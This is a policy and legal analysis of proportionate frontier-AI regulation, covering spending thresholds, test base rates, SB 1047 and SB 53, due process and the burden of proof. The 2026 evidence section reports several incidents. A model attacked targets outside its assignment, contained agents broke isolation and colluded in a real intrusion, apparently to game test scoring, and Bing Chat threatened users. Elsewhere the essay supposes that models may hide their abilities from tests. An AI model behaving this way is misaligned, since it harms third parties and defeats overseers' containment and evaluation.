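Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI companies instead of using individual models as the main trigger for regulation. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would exclude start-ups, and legislators would have to revise it less often than a model-based trigger because companies change more slowly than their models.

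Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. A developer might guard its research so badly that a hostile government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, if one can act on its own and the other can provide instructions for making a biological weapon. A law that covers only the properties of individual models would miss these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of management can suddenly make a sound product risky. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, but a manufacturer's conduct does not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

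Regulating the company also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a duty to report every new one would be either endless or easy to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and report major decisions in between.

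A company could try to escape a threshold for AI spending by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a trick would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller firms, and admit they have no very good answer to it. Bommasani and colleagues, with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, warned that thresholds based on company size could overlook important developers. They mostly criticize generic measures such as headcount, which would miss some leading AI firms and catch large companies in other industries. A threshold for AI spending would not catch those companies, but it would still miss some leading AI firms.

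If the disputed model's developer spends $2 billion a year on research, the Carnegie trigger would bring the developer under supervision long before the evaluator ran any tests. But an official could not decide whether to delay this release based on the size of that budget. A government could therefore use spending or compute to decide who must test, and use the test results to decide what happens to a particular model. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, likewise endorse the view that different AI policies need different criteria for whom they cover.

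This division also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because they must run the tests anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding such an ability brought a developer under regulation, the developer would do better not to look.

### What tests and incidents can add

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger, but their results can be imprecise and may not apply outside the test. Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%. More attempts on the same replica would narrow that range but would not show whether the replica resembles a real power company.

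A good test should also measure marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on this. For the disputed model, the evaluator could give a skilled team the same replica and the tools already on the market. The developer would be right that holding the model back achieves little if the team succeeded as often as the model did, but wrong if the team failed every time.

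Some developers set a warning level below the level they consider dangerous, which gives them time to prepare. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the warning level for cyberattacks, and that a successor might reach the dangerous level within months. At that level, a model would cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten. An inconclusive test can also justify precautions short of a ban. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

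Incidents provide real-world evidence, but a government that relies on them alone must wait for something to go wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those flights contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. They would also accept evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and comparable historical cases. Such evidence is weaker for AI than physics is for a bomb, so it usually supports a milder response.

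### The veto of SB 1047

California's argument over SB 1047 was largely about proportionality, though participants seldom used the word. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off the models they controlled. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

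Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". Under the proportionality test, this is an objection to suitability. He also objected, on what amount to grounds of necessity and balance, that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

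The o1-mini episode supports Newsom's point about small models. But a law that misses some dangers can still reduce others, and the natural way to fix a gap is to extend the law. The objection justifies a veto only if the false reassurance would have done more harm than the safety plans would have prevented, and Newsom offered no evidence of that.

His complaint about basic functions is stronger against some duties than others. Inspecting a chatbot every time it drafted an email would be wasteful, but a developer writes a safety plan for the whole model, however trivial most of its uses are. Limits on use also take effect only after the model has been built. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce rules about what users may do with it. He is largely right about models with published weights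 but overstates the problem for hosted models.

Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that protective rules should rest on an empirical study of how AI systems were developing. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. Both thought the state should act before a disaster, but they disagreed about how much it needed to know first.

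### When proof may come too late

That disagreement is an instance of the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may burden safe systems and waiting may leave people exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in abilities could make the harm impossible to prevent. It described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. One requires precautions when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release. They differ most when there is no good evidence at all, because the first allows the model's release and the second blocks it.

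Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence often make the dilemma worse. Companies control much of the evidence and do not always share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so a policy that acts only on existing evidence will neglect those that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years delaying regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. This history is a reason not to let the companies under scrutiny decide when the evidence is sufficient, though it does not show that AI companies are doing the same.

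The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules, because registering models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, which included the EU, China and the United States, fully required developers to have outsiders assess their models' risks.

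One objection is that these measures would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that several large developers had already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information later persuaded legislators to go further, it would have served its purpose. That answer is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for a test that a developer must finish before release. A slow test delays a product just as a stop order does, so a process rule of this kind needs a deadline.

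Bommasani and colleagues reach a compatible position. They take no side on particular bills, but they want governments to generate evidence through disclosure, outside testing and incident reports, and they reject the idea that only observed harm counts. Rishi Bommasani had earlier joined a group of researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised that group for vague proposals that others could use as an excuse for delay. The two sides now differ little on light duties and disagree mainly about how long governments should wait to impose a heavy restriction when the evidence remains poor.

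This reasoning would have justified requiring tests of the disputed model even before anyone suspected a danger to the power grid, but forbidding its release needs a more specific reason.

### The evidence from 2026

By the autumn of 2026, governments had much more information than Newsom did. The question is how much of it shows demonstrated danger, meaning danger supported by evidence that others can examine.

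On 1 September, OpenAI designated its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that none of its earlier models had reached on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began a limited release two days later. The designation deserves attention because it invites regulation, even though it also advertises how capable the product is. But OpenAI wrote the scale and applied it, so officials cannot use the designation to compare Astra with another company's model. The version on sale may also be less dangerous than the designation suggests, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that this version refuses advanced cyber requests. Outsiders therefore have good reason to test the model and its safeguards, and the designation is a poor substitute for their results.

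The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, tested a pre-release version of Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. In the disputed model's test, by contrast, the evaluator had told the model to attack. The institute's test took place in a simulation with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, so the result does not mean that Astra would misbehave in 29.2% of real tasks. A regulator who wanted to restrict the released version would need to see the same test with the filters on.

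The July intrusion at Hugging Face involved a real company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The intrusion shows that a developer's precautions can fail on a large scale and harm an outsider. It also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers, because the damage came from a company's internal work, which a rule about releases would not have covered.

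The intrusion is strong evidence for inspecting how OpenAI contains its agents and for limiting similar tests until the containment works. It is much weaker evidence for keeping finished models from hospitals or banks, because a single event does not show how often such failures occur or whether ordinary customers could cause one. It also does not show that the agents wanted to do harm. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

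### How many flagged models are dangerous

Even an accurate test can mislead when few models are dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government tests 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. The test catches 40 of the dangerous models (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the safe ones (10%), so most of the models it flags are safe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
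| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models are dangerous, which is about 30%. This surprises people who see that the test catches 80% of dangerous models and assume that a flagged model is 80% likely to be dangerous. In general, if b is the share of all models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then

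share of flagged models that are dangerous = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

A flag still raises the probability of danger from 5% to 30%, while a clean result lowers it to about 1%. But banning every flagged model would stop more than two safe models for each dangerous one. If a ban cost $2 billion per model in lost benefits, the 95 mistaken bans would cost $190 billion.

Now suppose the government instead holds each flagged model for a month and tests it again. During that month, the hold keeps the model off the market just as a ban would. At $50 million each, the 135 holds cost $6.75 billion. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, it will flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and nine or ten of the 95 safe ones. About 77% of the models that fail twice are dangerous, so failing twice is a far better basis for a lasting restriction. If the government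 then banned all the models that failed twice, banning the safe ones among them would cost about $19 billion instead of $190 billion.

Eight dangerous models fail the first test but pass the second, so a ban after the first test would have stopped them. About 9% of the models that fail once and then pass are dangerous, compared with 5% of all models before testing. It would be sensible to let their developers host them under close monitoring but not yet publish the weights. If one dangerous model could kill millions of people, missing eight would be too many, and the government should keep testing before it allows any of these models to be deployed.

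The result also depends on the second test being different from the first. If the evaluator attacked the same replica again, with the same alarms missing, a safe model that failed the first time would probably fail again. A model that had recognised the first test and hidden its abilities might also do so again. The second test of the disputed model therefore needs another team and a more realistic network, with one round of attempts that includes the developer's safeguards.

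The share of flagged models that are dangerous depends heavily on the share of all models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 1% of all models were dangerous, about 7% of flagged models would be, compared with 67% if 20% were. Evidence such as the British tests matters partly because it raises the estimated share among the newest models, so the same flag justifies more concern than it would have a few years ago.

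### Choosing a response

Restrictions should be allowed to be heavier when the evidence of danger is stronger or the possible harm is more severe, but some evidence is always needed, however severe the harm. When the possible harm is extreme and the evidence is weak, it is usually best to require tests and prevent irreversible steps, such as publishing the model's weights, until the results are available.

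In the table below, the disputed model belongs in the second row and the middle column, because another round of tests could settle the developer's objections. If those tests confirmed the danger with the safeguards on, the model would move down a row. The responses in the table are starting points, and each would still have to pass the proportionality test on the facts of the case.

| Evidence | Harm that courts can compensate | Many deaths or a long regional blackout | Harm from which society could not recover |
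|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible reasoning, but no test results | Ordinary liability | Registration and a duty to test | Outside tests before any release, and strict security for the weights |
| One test whose meaning is in dispute | Disclosure of the result and the developer's objections | A hold of a few weeks for different tests | A hold until different tests settle the dispute, with access only for testers |
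| Separate tests that agree, with safeguards on | Warnings and limits on the risky use | Access for vetted customers only, and no publication of weights | A stop order, with fixed dates for review |
| Actual harm or a breach that investigators have traced to the model | Compensation and a duty to fix the fault | Suspension of the use that caused it until an outsider has checked the repair | A stop order that includes internal use, and a ban if no safeguard works |

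## Setting the burden of proof and the operator's right to be heard

### Seven safeguards

Officials can choose a response that fits the evidence and still be wrong if the evidence is mistaken. The developer is often the first to see the mistake, because its engineers know which safeguards the evaluator switched off and how the released version would differ from the one tested. Procedural due process lets them explain this to someone who can still change the decision.

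Seven design choices determine how much that chance is worth.

| Safeguard | How it could work for the disputed model | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The regulator tells the developer what the evaluator found and what order it proposes | The developer cannot prepare an answer or suggest a milder measure |
| Reasons | A written decision explains why 6 successes in 20 attempts justify the order and answers the developer's objections | Nobody can distinguish a safety order from a political one, and the developer does not know what to fix |
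| Access to evidence | The developer gets the records of all 20 attempts and a description of the replica | Nobody discovers that the missing alarms explain the result |
| Hearing | The developer's engineers question the evaluator and present tests of their own | Officials settle a technical dispute after listening to one side |
| Impartial decision-maker | The person who decides did not run the investigation and owns no shares in a rival | An investigator has a motive to find that his own case was sound |
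| Deadline | The regulator decides within a fixed number of days, or the order lapses | The regulator can ban a model by never deciding |
| Appeal | A court can cancel or narrow the order | One official's mistake becomes permanent |

Written reasons also protect the regulator. Mark and Scher advise officials who refuse some developers more often than others to document why, because a single party can complain to US courts that the government has irrationally singled it out. In one such case, an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet.

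An appeal is a weak substitute for a good first hearing. Courts reviewing an agency's decision often have to accept its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. A judge could therefore overturn an order that misread the statute, yet feel bound to accept a doubtful finding that the replica resembled a real network. The developer needs its engineers present when the agency first decides that question.

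### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

How much procedure the US Constitution requires depends on a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits when the government concluded that he had recovered and stopped them. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments ended. To decide such a claim, a court weighs three factors:

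- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and effort that the safeguard would cost

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge. Before cutting off benefits, the agency offered people in his position a summary of the evidence, access to the file and a chance to reply in writing. Afterwards they could seek reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally review in court. If they won, they received every payment they had missed. The Court concluded that a claimant's only interest in an earlier hearing was uninterrupted income while the case went on. It had required something close to a trial beforehand in only one case, which concerned welfare payments.

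The second factor favours the developer in the case of the disputed model. The two sides disagree about how to interpret a single test, and questioning the evaluator could expose an error that an exchange of letters would not. The first factor is harder to judge. A suspension could cost the developer far more money than Eldridge stood to lose, but a large company can survive a bad quarter more easily than a disabled worker can survive without an income. A suspension might still ruin a small company with one product. On the third factor, the government has a strong interest in preventing a blackout, but a few days of hearings would do little to harm that interest unless the blackout could happen during those days.

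The decision against Eldridge also relied on the availability of back pay, which AI developers lack. A developer that wins its case after six months does not recover the customers it lost. A later hearing is therefore a worse remedy for a developer than it was for Eldridge, unless the legislature promises compensation for wrongful orders. Mark and Scher leave open whether the Constitution's ban on taking private property without payment would require compensation for restricting a model.

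The three factors have no set weights, so two careful judges could apply them to the same order and disagree. A legislature can reduce that uncertainty by writing the procedure into the statute instead of leaving a court to work it out after the first suspension.

### Acting first and hearing the developer afterwards

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying the poultry had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to destroy such food at once and did not provide for a hearing. The company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months in storage, leaving plenty of time for a hearing.

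In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let city inspectors seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. The Court reasoned that if a hearing always had to come first, the city would have to guard the food in the meantime, perhaps for a long time and perhaps without success. The legislature could reasonably decide that this was too dangerous. But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards, and the inspectors would then bear the burden of proving to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

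The inspectors had also closed the whole warehouse until the company gave up the barrels of poultry. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Suspending the disputed model would be like seizing the poultry, while shutting down all the developer's older models to make it cooperate would be like closing the warehouse.

The company's best argument was that once the city had destroyed the barrels, nobody could prove that the poultry had been good. Suspending an AI model avoids this problem because the weights still exist and both sides can keep testing them. An order to delete the weights would destroy that evidence, so it should wait for a full hearing. The 1908 remedy, a later suit for damages, is also weaker now because federal officials enjoy broad immunity from such suits, so a modern statute has to provide the later hearing itself.

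The statute at issue in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) let federal inspectors halt a coal mine immediately if it created an imminent danger, defined as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. Mine operators could ask for quick relief and a hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement, partly because the definition was specific enough to limit what an inspector could do. A similar definition would suit AI because it depends on whether the harm could happen faster than people could prevent it.

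In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a grand jury indictment can justify suspending a bank official before a hearing. The president of a small Iowa bank had been indicted for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. About six weeks later, the FDIC suspended him without hearing him first. The Court accepted this because the indictment came from a body outside the agency and gave substantial assurance that the suspension had some basis.

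The law entitled the banker to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable, and added that a suspended officer has an interest in the agency not deciding too hastily. Later, in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Court also allowed a state to suspend an employee without pay before giving him a hearing.

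A rival may release a better AI model within ninety days, so a statute that allows immediate suspension of a model should set a shorter limit than the banking law did. It should also require support for the suspension from someone outside the agency. A single disputed test is weaker support than an indictment, but if a second evaluator with no stake in the result independently reached the same finding, the regulator's support would be closer to what the FDIC had.

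### Working out whether to hear the developer first

Suppose a different model is already on sale, and new tests suggest that it can help people attack power grids. If officials suspend it without a hearing, there is a 30% chance that the order is wrongful. A five-day hearing beforehand would cut this to 15%. If a wrongful order costs $200 million, the hearing saves

(30% − 15%) × $200 million = $30 million

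on average. But customers go on using the model during those five days. If that adds a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss, the delay costs $100 million on average, so the government should suspend the model first and hold a hearing promptly. If it adds only a 0.01% chance, the delay costs $10 million and the hearing should come first. The two costs are equal at 0.03%.

The $30 million depends on how long a wrongful order lasts. Suppose a hearing held immediately after the suspension would catch the same mistakes and limit the loss in those cases to $20 million. Holding the hearing beforehand would then save only $3 million more than holding it afterwards, and suspending first would be better even at 0.01%. A developer that wants to avoid sudden suspensions might have mixed feelings about a prompt later hearing, since it makes such suspensions easier to justify. If the later hearing could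 be months away, the case for hearing the developer first is much stronger.

No official can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance in an afternoon. The calculation is more useful to a legislator, who can turn it into a rule that requires a hearing first unless serious harm could plausibly happen before the hearing ends. The rule could also require the official to state in writing what the harm is and why it might happen so soon. A judge could then check those reasons a few days later, although writing them down would not make the official's estimate accurate.

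The disputed model is an easy case because the developer does not plan to release it for four weeks, which leaves time for a five-day hearing and a ruling before anyone is exposed to the released model. If the developer announced that it would publish the weights the next day, an official could reasonably forbid publication until the hearing was over, because publication is irreversible and a five-day delay would do the developer relatively little harm.

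### When the developer's entitlement begins

Mark and Scher think that procedural due process poses little obstacle to approval regulation, provided that the law states when a developer becomes entitled to develop or release its model. They rely on the Supreme Court's 1972 decision about David Roth, who taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract. The university did not renew the contract and gave no reason. The Court held that the university owed him neither a reason nor a hearing, because he had only hoped for another year and had no legitimate claim to one.

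They contrast this with *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents unless they posted security for the damage. Drivers already had an interest in keeping their licences, so before suspending one, Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. On this reasoning, a company that has only applied for an AI licence is in much the same position as Roth, while a company that holds one is closer to the Georgia driver. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that approval begin early in development, before a developer can claim much of an entitlement, and that licences expire unless the developer renews them.

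The argument is strongest for a model that nobody has started to build. A developer that reads the statute before spending anything cannot easily claim that the government took away something it already had. The argument is weaker for the disputed model, whose developer paid for training and signed contracts when no permit was required. A statute passed next week could define future entitlements, but it would not erase the developer's existing interest in a finished product.

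In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a legislature may decide whether to create a property interest but, once it has, cannot decide how little procedure is enough to take it away. The Court later summarised the case as requiring a limited hearing before dismissal, and a fuller one afterwards, for a public employee whom the state could dismiss only for cause. An AI licence that officials could cancel only for stated safety reasons would probably carry similar protection, even if the statute promised no hearing.

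Licences that expire create another difficulty. If the developer has no right to renewal, the regulator can refuse it without explanation, just as the university refused Roth. The developer might then avoid criticising the regulator, or do it favours, as the renewal date approaches. Rules requiring US agencies to have evidence for their decisions and apply their criteria consistently would give some protection. But a wrongful refusal keeps a useful model from hospitals whether or not its developer was legally entitled to release it, so a legislature that wants accurate decisions has good reason to offer applicants notice, an explanation and a hearing even where the Constitution does not require them.

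### When a restriction limits speech

A developer that cannot show it is entitled to a licence may still claim a right to free expression. Whether that claim succeeds depends partly on what the government restricts.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and teach Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. US export law required a licence because it treated encryption software as a kind of weapon. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his software was speech. Mark and Scher write that the appeals court declined to treat object code as speech. Object code is the version of a program that a machine runs, and it instructs the machine without conveying ideas to a reader. They place model weights in the same category, since people don't discuss the trillions of numbers individually. Engineers do write, read and argue about training algorithms, so those probably are protected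 as speech. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

One objection is that nobody can separate a language model's conduct from its expression, because its purpose is to produce language. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect its output as the user's speech, partly because US law also recognises a right to receive information. They do not expect courts to treat the model itself as a speaker. If they are right, a complete ban on the disputed model could limit its customers' speech even though the weights themselves had no protection.

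The government faces the hardest test if it tries to stop researchers from publishing. In 1971 it asked the courts to prevent the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher take from this case the standard that the government can block only publication that will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. The Court's own short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so a later court could define the standard somewhat differently.

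A district court did grant such a ban in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The judge reasoned that free speech is worth nothing to people the bomb has killed. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent exists for suppressing research because of a speculative danger, even an existential one, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 showed that AI agents can damage a real company, but it would not prove that printing a particular research paper would surely lead to a disaster.

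Permits are easier to defend than bans on publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court set conditions for permit schemes that affect speech. With later cases, Mark and Scher reduce the requirements to four:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a permit
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
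- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

These safeguards may be unnecessary if a court finds that the scheme does not depend on what anyone says. The government would then only have to show that its rule was substantially related to an important interest. A rule that targets particular content faces strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think AI tests could fall into either category. Checking whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon involves looking at content. The disputed model's test is easier to defend as neutral because it measures whether the model can break into a network, regardless of the words it uses.

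A restriction can survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a predicted harm can support a restriction on speech. The analogy is limited because the organisations had a record of violence, while most customers of a general-purpose model have done nothing wrong. It fits a rule about weapons instructions much better than a ban on an entire model. Since nobody knows which standard a court would choose, it makes sense to include the four safeguards in any licensing statute from the start.

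### Who should have to prove what

The last of these safeguards seems to contradict approval regulation, in which the developer must demonstrate safety. A statute can resolve part of this conflict by dividing the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if that evidence leaves the matter unsettled. A law could require the developer to run tests and submit the results, while requiring the regulator to persuade a court that those results justify a refusal. The regulator could then reject an application that lacked test results, but could not reject a complete one merely because some doubt remained.

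A legislature might still prefer to make the developer carry both burdens. The developer knows its model best and would have a strong reason to investigate if doubt counted against it. US law often makes private parties prove their case, and Eldridge had a continuing duty to show with medical evidence that he could not work. But he had to prove one fact about one person, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model would have to prove that nobody could use it to do serious harm in any of countless ways. A cautious official could always ask for another test, and a large company could afford to keep running tests long after a small one had given up.

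Placing both burdens on the state prevents this and protects developers from officials who act on suspicion. But it also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, as a test-based trigger can. Officials would therefore first need the power to demand tests and inspect records.

Under a mixed rule, the state carries the burden of proof until a trigger shifts it to the developer. The banking law in *Mallen* worked this way. The FDIC could not suspend a banker just because he had failed to prove his honesty, but after he was indicted, he had to show that his continued service would not threaten depositors or public confidence. For AI, the trigger could be an evaluation result above a threshold the regulator had published in advance, confirmed by an evaluator independent of the regulator. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards or access limits reduced the danger enough.

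The burden of proof should shift to the developer only for the danger that the test revealed. If the disputed model failed a test of attacks on power grids, its developer should have to prove the model safe in that respect, but should not also have to prove that it could not help anyone design a weapon. The trigger also loses its value if the regulator can activate it alone, because the regulator could then shift the burden in any case it expected to lose.

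A statute must also set the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be before the party with the burden wins. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, W the cost of wrongly restricting a safe model, and D the cost of wrongly leaving a dangerous one in use. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as

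p > W ÷ (W + D)

The civil standard of "more likely than not" fits this formula only if the two mistakes are equally costly. Suppose that suspending a safe model for a month costs $50 million, and leaving a dangerous one in use for that month costs $200 million on average. Suspension is justified if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 20%. If permanently banning a safe model costs $2 billion, and leaving a dangerous one in use permanently costs $800 million, a ban is justified only above about 71%. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 models, about 30% of those that failed one test were dangerous, compared with about 77% of those that failed two independent tests. On these figures, one failure would justify a month's suspension but not a ban, while two would justify either.

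The standard of proof should depend on the kind of order. A sensible statute would let the regulator suspend a model briefly on moderate evidence but require much stronger evidence the longer the suspension lasted. If the regulator could not produce that evidence by the deadline, the suspension would end.

### Evidence that the developer may not see

None of this helps a developer that cannot find out what the evidence is, and governments sometimes have good reasons to keep it secret. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group plans to use a certain model but be unable to say so without exposing an informant. The replica used to test the disputed model might copy a real power company's defences. Evaluators also keep test questions private, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass.

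Secrecy can also keep a case out of court. Mark and Scher describe how US agencies often use internal discipline rather than prosecution against people who leak classified information, because a public trial could reveal more of it. A regulator with secret evidence about an AI model might likewise pressure the developer privately rather than issue an order that a court could examine. Critics raised a similar concern about the secrecy surrounding the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

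The mildest remedy is to give the developer everything that is not secret, with a summary of the rest. A federal appeals court required part of this in 2014, after President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. A summary is useful only if it is specific. For example, a developer could respond to a finding that its model reached the controls in 6 of 20 attempts on a network without alarms, but not to a bare claim that the model "poses risks to infrastructure".

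Another remedy is to show the evidence to someone acting for the developer. In Eldridge's time, people on disability benefits could not read the medical reports in their files, but a representative could, even a friend or relative. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a "curious limitation" and thought it did little harm. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. After seeing it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. This restriction would be a serious handicap in a dispute about AI, because a lawyer might read the whole test record without realising that the missing alarms mattered. The court should therefore let the advocate work with a cleared engineer, if possible one from the developer's staff.

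A judge can also read the evidence in private. The judge may find that the government has exaggerated or kept harmless material secret, but will find it hard to spot a technical mistake if only one side's experts are heard.

Secret evidence is easier to handle in AI cases than in most national security disputes, because the evidence is mainly about software that both sides can examine. If the government cannot reveal its replica, a neutral evaluator can build another that copies no real company and repeat the attack there. The developer could then receive the second result in full. An informant's report about a planned attack cannot be tested this way, but it might justify suspending a model for a few days while officials warned the likely targets. A longer restriction should depend on evidence that the developer, or at least a security-cleared advocate and engineer acting for it, has had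 a real chance to challenge.

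## Requiring tests, disclosure and audits while developers decide on release

A developer needs fewer procedural protections if the state leaves it to decide whether to release a model. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law that gives no one outside the company the power to block a release. The laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, assess their models, disclose the results and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to give auditors access.

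### The disputed model under California's law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SB 53 counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, so it can cover an unreleased model, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would count only what a system had earned. Suppose the disputed model's developer is large enough for the main duties to apply.

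The developer must first publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes and how it reviews them before release. California lets the developer decide what the framework says but can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. If the framework promised to hold back any model that reached a power company's controls in more than 25% of attempts, the developer would break that promise by releasing the disputed model, which reached them in 30%.

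The developer could change the framework, though. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The developer could apparently raise its limit to 40% today, release the model in four weeks as planned, and publish the change two days later. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would prevent this and add almost no burden.

By the day of release, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments it made under its framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the evaluator tested the disputed model on its own initiative, the developer could argue that the report need not include the result. The developer may also release the report on the same day as the model, which would give power companies no time to prepare.

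SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. For a cyberattack, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition would therefore cover a regional blackout if a criminal told the disputed model to cause it and left it to work, but might not cover the same blackout if the criminal supervised every step.

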